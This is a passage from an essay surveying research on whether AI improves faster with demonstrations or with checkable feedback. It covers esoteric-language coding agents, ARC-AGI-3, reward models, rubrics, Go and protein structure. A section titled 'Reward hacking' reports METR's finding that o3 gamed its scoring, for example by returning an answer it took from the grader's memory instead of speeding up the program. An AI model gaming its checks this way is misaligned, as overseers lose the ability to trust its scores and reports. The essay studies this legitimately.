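The follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), changed the working conditions instead. Each model worked as an agent through all 80 problems in a language. It could write files, run programs without limit and keep its work from one problem to the next. It had three submissions per problem, and each returned the number of hidden tests passed but not the tests themselves. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

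| Language | GitHub repositories | Best score in the first study | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% over the four languages, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. Repeated sessions differed by at most two problems. The appendix lists the Kimi model as kimi-k2-thinking, the name of an earlier Kimi model, so the 11.3% may not be K2.5's score.

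GPT-5.4 can't simply have memorised the answers, since it had failed on nearly all the same problems a few months earlier. According to the logs, it and Opus mostly stopped writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 directly and instead wrote Python programs that generated the code. The researchers call this metaprogramming, and the instructions didn't suggest it.

On the fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers, Opus switched from writing Brainfuck by hand to writing a Python program that generated it. The handwritten program was 1,884 bytes long and failed. The generator produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed every test. A Brainfuck programmer has to remember what each memory cell holds and where the pointer is, and one mistake breaks everything after it. The generator named the cells and tracked the pointer automatically. It also turned common operations, such as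 copying a number, into Python functions that Opus could reuse on later problems.

When the researchers banned generators, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. These drops may overstate the effect of losing generators, because the ban also took away the agents' command line. The choice of Python for the generators mattered little. Opus solved 63 and GPT-5.4 solved 77 with generators in JavaScript, and they solved 55 and 79 with Rust.

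Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved far more Brainfuck problems than the five it had solved in the first study. Unlimited trial runs and a persistent workspace probably explain some of the increase, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much.

#### Which models could use the feedback

The researchers then tried to teach the weaker agents the same method. Written advice drawn from Opus's work barely helped. Adding a small library of working helper code, with no solved problems in it, helped two of the three a lot.

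| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | With advice | With advice and code | Befunge-98: alone | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

*Problems solved out of 80, from Sharma and colleagues.*

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently follow the strategy but couldn't write the helper code it required. The helper code was itself a demonstration, though a very small one and mostly in Python. Haiku made no progress even when given the code.

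Extra feedback had equally uneven effects. Sharma and colleagues limited the number of trial runs per problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30, or set no limit. Opus solved more problems as the limit rose, while Haiku scored low at every limit. This resembles the pass-rate problem in reinforcement learning, because an interpreter's error messages help only an agent that can use them to improve its program.

For the strongest models, feedback and transfer largely replaced demonstrations in the target language. But the transfer came from ordinary programming, which has more demonstrations than almost any other skilled work. The result is therefore evidence against a version of the demonstration claim limited to records of the task itself. It fits much better with the quantization model, in which a rare task can be made up of common skills.

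A forecaster who looked only at familiar work could easily miss this difference between models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real Python projects, the six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6%, and Kimi beat both Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini. On the esoteric languages, the best and worst of the same six were 88 points apart. How much a shortage of records delays automation seems to depend heavily on the model.

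### The same questions in other human languages

Translation avoids the awkwardness problem because a maths problem in Swahili should be about as difficult for a Swahili speaker as the English version is for an English speaker. If a model does worse in Swahili, difficulty for humans is unlikely to explain it.

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM model on 250 school maths problems that translators had put into ten languages. PaLM solved more than 40% of them in every language, including Swahili and Bengali, which each made up less than 0.01% of its training data, compared with about 78% for English. Having several thousand times less text lowered the model's accuracy somewhat, but the drop was far smaller than the collapse in Brainfuck.

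The gap persisted in newer models. In *MMLU-ProX* (2025), Xuan, Yang and colleagues gave 36 models the same exam questions in 29 languages. Scores differed by up to 24.3 percentage points between well-documented and poorly documented languages. Some of this difference may come from flawed translations, or from questions about American law that suit English better. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also tend to split rarer languages into more pieces, which makes the same question longer for the model.

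Data still matter in these results, because models do worse in poorly documented languages. But a model doesn't have to learn arithmetic again for each language. It needs enough Swahili to understand the question, and it can use arithmetic learned from data in other languages. That is probably why the number of records in a language predicts performance much less well than it would if the model had to learn arithmetic from those records alone.

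### Counting how often a fact occurs

An older group of studies directly counted how often terms appear in the training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J, an open model with public training data. The model multiplied much more accurately by 24 than by 23, which is less common in the data. On some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. Anyone who can do long multiplication would find the common and rare numbers about equally hard.

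In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% on questions with ten such documents to more than 55% on questions with 10,000, or roughly ten points for each tenfold increase. Common facts might just be easier, so they also retrained a model without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that the amount of data affects accuracy.

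Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for images in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. Across 34 models and five training datasets, each equal gain in accuracy on a concept required multiplying the number of examples of that concept by roughly the same factor.

Later work suggests that these results apply to recall more than to reasoning. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared the answers of a family of models with word patterns in their training data. The answers followed the data most closely on factual questions, and this dependence increased with model size. In translation and reasoning, larger models produced more novel output. The study of single tokens by Wang, Yang and colleagues extends the link between frequency and accuracy to timing.

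It makes sense that data frequency matters more for recall than for reasoning. A model can't work out a stranger's birthplace by reasoning, so it has to have seen it or look it up. It can work out 23 times 18 with a general method, and once it has learned the method, how often 23 appears in the training data should no longer matter. Jobs contain both kinds of work, so the frequency studies are a good guide to the parts that depend on obscure facts, at least where the model can't search for them, but a poor guide to the parts that depend on general methods.

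### Games with no records at all

ARC-AGI-3 removes demonstrations almost entirely. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as a collection of small turn-based games made for the test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions. Nothing explains what the squares represent, what the actions do or how to win.

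ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the organisation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and that people could solve every game. The score compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the number people took on their first try. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that human baseline, so a system can finish many levels and still score badly.

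Claude Opus 4.6 led at the benchmark's launch with 0.50%, R&D World reports. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July. At the start of September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. By November, less than eight months after the benchmark's launch, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

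#### Memory and better models

Part of the improvement came from giving models more memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with both settings on, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

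Memory matters so much because the player has to produce its own data. Each action reveals something about the rules, but a model that doesn't retain its reason for trying an action loses most of that information.

But the models improved too. On the standard setup, which didn't change, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in about two months. ARC Prize examined GPT-6 Astra's notes and found that the model had invented a compact, code-like notation for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what sequence of moves to make. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

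Zeng and colleagues built the same idea into the software around a model, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their system, Schema, has the model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it, although some of the gain came from replaying the lower-scoring games at a higher effort setting and keeping the better result.

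As in the Brainfuck experiment, the models succeeded here by turning something unfamiliar into code, which they knew very well, and then checking the code against the world. This suggests that programming skill, which comes in large part from plentiful data, now makes up for missing data elsewhere.

#### Whether the games had to be new to the model

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) shows how quickly records of how to do a task can appear once one model has succeeded at it. An agent running GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals for them. A smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then read the manuals and scored 96.42. The second score shows that a capable model can supply demonstrations for a weaker one, but it is not evidence that a model can succeed without them.

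Entries to the ARC Prize competition give clearer evidence because the entrants publish their methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training on the test games, though one of the submitted versions used weights from reinforcement learning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

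Much less is public about GPT-6. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it impressive but complains that we don't know how it works or how robust its abilities are. OpenAI may have trained it on large numbers of similar games. Such games are cheap to make, and each one has a clear signal of whether the player has won, so they would suit reinforcement learning well. If OpenAI did this, the result would be evidence of what practice with verifiable feedback can do, but much weaker evidence of how models cope with something truly new.

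Either way, ARC-AGI-3 counts against the simple demonstration claim, since a lack of records held the best models back for only a few months after launch. The feedback claim fits this result better, because the games respond immediately to every action and it is clear when a player has won. As ARC Prize points out, the games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

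Many other models still fail. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% in October and Inkling 2 Small at 2.55% in November, although both score around 80% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of static puzzles with worked examples. The list omits the setup used for each score, so these figures may overstate how far the two models trail GPT-6.2. They still fit the results from the esoteric languages, where the strongest agents could do without demonstrations but the weaker ones mostly couldn't.

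## Experiments that change the feedback

A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game finds out immediately whether it has won, but most work gives no such signal. Advice, for example, can't be checked with a test suite, so on a strict reading of verifier's law, AI should learn to give good advice late. It might learn sooner if training on checkable tasks also improves its advice, or if a model trained on people's judgements can check the advice. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on small models.

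### Training on one subject and testing on another

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on one of six subjects at a time, then tested it on all six. The subjects were maths, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting a short Python program's output, or the input it received). Each run used 3,000 examples. Answers in every subject could be checked automatically, but a model that wasn't trained on tables shows roughly how well models would answer table questions if nobody could check the answers.

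| Subject tested | Gain from training on that subject | Average gain from training on one of the other five | Gain from training on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 17.0 | 10.6 | 19.5 |
| Code | 9.3 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Science | 3.7 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Logic | 25.4 | 2.5 | 23.7 |
| Simulation | 8.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Tables | 23.2 | 4.3 | 21.7 |

*Gains over the untrained model in percentage points, with averages worked out from the results of Cheng and colleagues.*

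Training only on other subjects produced more than 60% of the gain in maths but only a tenth of the gain in logic. Science improved more from training on any other subject than from training on its own examples. Science answers were too varied to check with a simple rule, so a small language model marked them, and the researchers describe this verifier as noisier than the others. Training on a subject with a poor check may therefore help less than training on a different subject with a good one, though this is one result from one set of runs.

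Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. In their account, the model had already read a great deal of maths, code and science, so almost any reasoning practice brought out abilities it already had. It had seen far fewer logic puzzles and had to learn to solve them. Cheng says the team assumes this explanation in *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*, an article by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers work. They didn't count how often each subject appeared in the pretraining data.

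Some indirect evidence comes from giving the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, the untrained model should catch up. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up at 64 attempts on AIME, a hard American school maths competition. It never caught up on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives where and owns what. But a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its untrained version on AIME too, so the maths result may not hold for stronger models.

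The explanation has other problems. Table questions gained about as many points from training on other subjects as code did, and look different only because training on tables helped them so much. The simulation tests mostly require reading Python, which is common in pretraining data, yet training on code raised their scores by only 1.5 points. Difficulty also matters. Within maths and code, the easier tests gained much more from training on other subjects than the harder ones did. Scores that started near zero barely changed. Since the logic and simulation tests included some of the hardest, the study can't fully separate the effect of an unfamiliar subject from the effect of difficulty.

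#### Which subjects help the others

A study a year later used nearly the same data but found a rather different pattern. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that training a small model on tables raised its simulation score by 14.6 points, while training on maths raised it by 5.0. In the earlier study, training on tables had raised simulation by 2.5. The later study used a different model and added an easier simulation test, and easier tests seem to benefit more from transfer. Even with these differences, the later results are a reason to reconsider any conclusion from the first study that simulation needs its own training.

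Yang and colleagues also found that maths and code, the subjects developers use most for reinforcement learning, helped other subjects least. They attribute this to pretraining as well, saying that if a model already knows a lot of maths, more practice improves a specialised skill rather than its general reasoning. However, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that maths was the most helpful of four subjects and improved all the others, although training on the others left maths unchanged or made it worse. That paper compares provable lower limits on accuracy rather than accuracy itself, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that the ranking depends on the model, the list of subjects and the measure.

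Some transfer is surprisingly large. For *REASONING GYM* (2025), Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues wrote more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. But training on algebra or games slightly lowered the model's score on ARC's visual puzzles.

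*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 models trained for maths. Those trained by reinforcement learning carried their improvement over to other tasks better than those trained to imitate worked solutions. Practice with feedback may therefore help more than demonstrations with tasks that have neither.

A skill without its own check can therefore improve, but nobody can yet reliably predict how much it will improve or which other subjects will help it most.

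### A learned grader in place of an automatic check

The other possibility is to replace the check with a reward model, which is trained on a large collection of preferences between answers to score new ones. It doesn't need a correct answer to compare against, so it can score a poem or advice as easily as a sum.

Comparisons between reward models and automatic checks usually change the task along with the feedback, because developers use reward models on conversation and automatic checks on maths. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. Each run used the same 4-billion-parameter starting model, the same training algorithm and 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from the web on many academic subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The grader was either a verifier, which compared the final answer with a known one,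 or a reward model that was not given the correct answer.

| Training prompts | Grader | School maths (MATH500) | Hard maths (AIME) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 65.9 |
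| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

*Scores in per cent, from Yin and colleagues. The conversation score is the share of comparisons won against an old version of GPT-4, with another language model as judge.*

The model trained on chat without an answer key did almost as well in maths and code as the model trained on maths problems with checked answers. The maths-trained model did better on the AIME problems, but when Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the chat-trained version scored higher on AIME, at 15.7% against 13.5%.

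In conversation, by contrast, scores with a verifier did not rise above about 65%, whichever prompts the model had practised on. Another model, trained with the same kind of verifier on 46 times as many web questions, reached only 65.0%. With the reward model, scores rose as the prompts became more open-ended. Training with a verifier first and then a reward model gave the best result on school maths, 83.2%, and a conversation score of 80.3%.

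#### What is left of verifier's law

These results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of verifier's law, in which each skill needs its own objective check, because conversation improved a great deal without one. But Wei's five conditions don't require an answer key. A reward model meets three of them because it is fast, can score many answers at once and can rank them. It does worse on the other two, objective truth and low noise. The results are consistent with a broader version of the law, in which partial verifiability helps partially. That version makes weaker predictions, though, because a reward model can score almost anything.

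Reward models also make records important again. A reward model for conversation learns from people's comparisons of many thousands of answers. These people don't have to write good answers themselves, as they would for demonstrations, but someone still has to collect their comparisons. A reward model would have little to learn from in a field where experts have left few judgements or disagree about most of them.

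The maths half of the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which even random or deliberately wrong rewards improved maths scores, especially in the Qwen family, which includes both of Yin's main models. If almost any reward brings out a Qwen model's maths ability, a reward model's success in doing so isn't very informative. The gains also came quickly, with the model reaching 76.4% on school maths and 83.5% on code after only 1,000 chat prompts. Yin and colleagues also found the same overall pattern with a small Llama model, which weakens this objection.

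Their maths problems were also easy enough for a noisy grader to be useful. The untrained model solved about 72% of the school problems. At that pass rate, a grader that accepted 5% of wrong answers would still give about 98% of its rewards to right ones. On problems the model rarely solves, the same grader would give most of its rewards to wrong answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reward model could teach a system to do research mathematics.

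The conversation scores have a different weakness. One language model supplied the rewards and another judged the results, and the two may share biases that people don't have. For example, reward-model training made answers longer, and judges often score longer answers higher. After Yin and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still led the maths-trained one by 77.0% to 62.8%. A different judge gave all the models lower scores but ranked them in the same order. These checks are sensible, but they don't replace human ratings.

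The study is also weak evidence about jobs, because it tested small models on single questions. The models wrote one reply of at most 3,072 tokens, without long reasoning beforehand, and each training run took about three hours on eight graphics cards. An agent that works for a day makes hundreds of decisions, and a grader who sees only the result can't easily tell which of them were good. Longer training also gives a model more opportunity to find answers that the reward model overrates, and a short run could easily end before this became a problem.

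### Grading against an expert's answer

Grading is easier with a good answer to compare against. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used such answers to extend reinforcement learning to subjects like medicine, law, economics and psychology, where simple rules don't work well. In their exam data, only 60.3% of maths problems and 45.4% of questions from many subjects had a single numerical answer that a rule could check.

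Their method has four steps:

1. Take an exam question with an answer written by an expert. They used a collection of 638,000 college-level multiple-choice questions and removed the wrong options, so the model had to produce an answer rather than choose one.
2. Let the model being trained write a solution.
3. Show a grading model the question, the last step of the solution and the expert's answer, and ask whether the two answers match.
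4. Use the verdict as the reward, either as a plain yes or no or as the grader's confidence in its verdict.

The grader only has to recognise that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, which is much easier than knowing medicine. Two large models from different developers agreed closely on these verdicts, with a kappa above 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Su and colleagues then had the larger grader judge 160,000 attempts and trained a model a tenth of its size on the verdicts, so that grading took much less compute.

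Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 15.0% of the multi-subject questions correctly. Training with a rule that looked for the expert's wording in the answer raised this to 24–26%, depending on the algorithm. Training with the small grader raised it to as much as 31.2%. With 100,000 training questions instead of 30,000, it reached 35.0%. An untrained model with ten times as many parameters scored 22.6%.

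The same model marked these tests and supplied the verdicts used to train the small grader, so some of the improvement could come from learning to write in a way that model accepts. A larger limitation is that the questions came from exams, which need settled answers for examiners to mark against. The method makes more subjects checkable, but only for questions whose answers an expert can write down in advance. In medicine, for example, it suits questions about drug interactions better than decisions about when to stop treatment.

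### Grading against a rubric

Where many different answers could be good, an expert can instead write down what a good answer should contain. This list is called a rubric, and a grading model goes through it point by point. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a rubric for planning an experiment gives five points for a control group, three for a large enough sample and two for naming the main source of error. A plan with a control group and a named source of error, but too small a sample, scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. The rubric gives partial credit, as Wei's fifth condition requires. It also replaces the vague question of whether the plan is good with narrow ones that a grader is less likely to get wrong.

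Writing a separate rubric for every task takes a lot of expert time. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, avoided most of it by having a language model extract research goals and matching rubrics from published papers. The model being trained wrote a plan for each goal without seeing the rubric, and a frozen copy of it graded the plan using the rubric. Over 225 hours of assessment, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals and approved of 84% of the rubrics.

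This is better evidence than a conversation benchmark, because people judged the plans and planning research is skilled work without an automatic check. It also depends on records, since the rubrics came from papers. But the experts judged plans that nobody had carried out. A plan can meet every criterion in a rubric and still fail for a reason the rubric's author didn't think to include, and this tends to happen in research. Rubrics are therefore more useful in fields where experts can say beforehand what makes work good than in fields where they recognise good work only when they see it.

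### Passing the tests and doing the job

Even programming, the standard example of a checkable skill, is only partly checkable. Tests show whether a program does what it should in the cases they cover, but not whether another programmer can understand it or whether it fits with the rest of the project.

METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) measured the difference by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff reviewed samples of the code as a maintainer would and found none that could be merged into the project without further work. Even code that worked tended to have too few tests of its own, poor documentation or untidy formatting.

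Eighteen tasks is a small sample, and the model might have done better with clearer instructions about the projects' standards. But the pattern is what the feedback claim predicts within a single job, since AI got good at the part that tests measure before the part that only a reader can judge. Difficulty for humans doesn't explain this order very well, because a person who can write a correct change to a large program can usually document it too.

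The coding company Cognition launched its FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark in October 2026. It uses the stricter standard of whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. In the comparison that Anthropic published the following month, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. They suggest that models have improved at the parts of programming that ordinary tests miss, but that a maintainer would still reject about half of the best model's work on this benchmark. A forecast based only on test results would predict that programming will be automated earlier than it will be.

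### Reward hacking

The gap can also widen because a model exploits it. In reward hacking, training reinforces a trick that the check accepts. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as the trick scores as well as honest work and is easier to find.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often OpenAI's o3 engaged in reward hacking. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it instead searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned that. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) across a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) across a larger set of mostly software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks but usually not in the others. Hiding the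 scoring program helps, then, though a model in training can still discover a weakness in it by trial and error.

Because of reward hacking, it is misleading to count a task as checkable just because a check exists. An automatic score for AI research is fast and easy to compute, and seems to meet most of Wei's conditions, but o3 hacked the reward in nearly a third of its attempts, which shows that the score could rise without any research getting done. The same problem arises when developers use benchmarks to grade alignment work.

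More training with a weak check can lower a model's accuracy. Su and colleagues increased the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000 and compared their trained grader with the rule that looked for the expert's wording. Accuracy on the multi-subject questions rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the grader but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule, just above the 15.0% the model scored before training. In maths, accuracy with the rule peaked at 63.1% at 60,000 questions, then fell to 51.7%.

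The researchers don't say what went wrong. An answer that mentions several possibilities is more likely to contain the expert's wording, so the model may have learned to hedge. The rule also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so training may have pushed the model away from good habits. In either case, a developer who watched training for only the first 60,000 maths questions would have thought the check was good enough.

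## Hard problems with ample data or cheap checking

Some checks are much harder to cheat than that rule. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and anyone can test two proposed factors of a number by multiplying them. Five fields that people find very hard differ in their mix of checks and demonstrations.

| Field | Demonstrations | Check | Difficulty for people | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 160,000 human games for the first AlphaGo, none for AlphaGo Zero | Exact and instant | Professionals train from childhood | AI beat a top professional in 2016, and did without human games in 2017 |
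| Protein structure | About 170,000 measured structures by 2020 | Instant against a known structure, slow for a new one | Measuring one structure can take months or years | Blind tests from 1994, near-laboratory accuracy in 2020 |
| Mathematics | A huge literature, but much less machine-readable proof | Exact for machine-readable proofs, expert readers for the rest | Few people can do research, and nobody had solved the open problems | Olympiad gold level in 2025, hundreds of open problems in 2026 |
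| Factoring | Unlimited pairs of numbers and their factors | One multiplication | Nobody knows a fast method | Record of 829 bits in 2020, 896 bits in 2026 |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | 1.5 million human games, without the keystrokes | Automatic score | Many players never win | No program close to winning in 2021, language models still very weak in 2024 |

### Go without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo started from demonstrations. Its developers trained a network to predict the moves in 160,000 games between strong players, then improved it through games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, knew the rules but saw no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, had it start with random moves and improve in a loop:

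1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations, using its network to decide which look promising. This search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
2. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred, as well as the winner.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

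The search therefore produces new demonstrations, each a little better than the network could produce alone. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself, about 30 times as many as the first AlphaGo had learned from. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was stronger at first and stayed better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

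Few fields can copy this loop, because it requires an exact simulator that is cheap enough to run millions of times.

Even with a perfect check on its results, a program learns only about the situations it meets in training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading program that learned mainly through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by surrounding large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. People then learned the method and beat KataGo with it. Such positions probably came up too rarely in self-play for KataGo to learn to handle them.

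### Proteins and RNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for about 50 years biologists tried to predict the shape from the chain. Self-play was no use because no simulator gives the right shape with little computation, and measuring a shape in a laboratory can take months or years. But biologists had kept their measurements in the Protein Data Bank, which they founded in 1971 with seven structures and which held about 170,000 by 2020. Each entry pairs a chain with its shape, so the archive provided both demonstrations to learn from and answers for checking predictions.

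DeepMind's AlphaFold also used billions of protein sequences whose shapes nobody had measured. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across related species are likely to be close to each other. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) found in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that accuracy dropped substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives. They also had an early version predict shapes for about 350,000 more sequences and trained on its most confident predictions.

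The field also had a trustworthy test. Every two years since 1994, teams in the CASP competition have tried to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, where a score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement.

Like protein, RNA is a chain that folds, and laboratories measure its shape with many of the same methods, but structures of RNA on its own make up only about 1% of the Protein Data Bank. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch et al., 2025) reports the results of the 2024 competition, in which 65 groups predicted 42 structures of RNA and DNA, alone or bound to other molecules. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, no prediction of a previously unseen natural RNA structure scored above 0.8. The best groups all relied on human experts, and accuracy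 mostly depended on whether the data bank already held a closely related structure. After allowing for the availability of related structures, the assessors found no notable improvement over earlier blind tests.

A separate contest with more than 1,700 teams and 43 unreleased structures provided similar evidence. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (2025) reports that the top three programs did about as well as the best groups at CASP16. The winning method searched the archive for similar structures to copy and used no deep learning.

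This fits the demonstration claim well, but the two molecules differ in more than their archives. RNA has four building blocks where proteins have 20, so its sequences carry less information about which parts touch, and many RNA molecules are floppy. An experiment on proteins also suggests that the number of structures isn't the whole explanation. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz et al., 2024) retrained a copy of AlphaFold on smaller and smaller parts of the protein archive. With 10,000 chains, about 7.6% of the training set, the model was almost as accurate as with the full set. Accuracy was clearly lower with 1,000 chains but did not collapse. Variety may matter more than the number of structures, and many RNA entries are repeated measurements of the same few molecules, such as those in the ribosome.

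### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has a large literature, and its proofs can in principle be checked perfectly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results took one prompt to one agent. The average result used roughly as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

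According to the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems tried. For comparison, Quanta Magazine reports that a website collecting the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions listed nearly 1,000 of them by August 2025. Over the previous 20 months, 111 had changed from open to solved, in some cases only because somebody had found an old proof.

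Two larger results followed in November. One concerned polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. In 1957, Warren Hirsch suggested that any two corners of a polytope are at most $n - d$ edges apart, where $n$ is the number of sides and $d$ the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that attention then shifted to whether some polynomial in $n$ and $d$ could serve as a limit, and that researchers disagreed about the answer.

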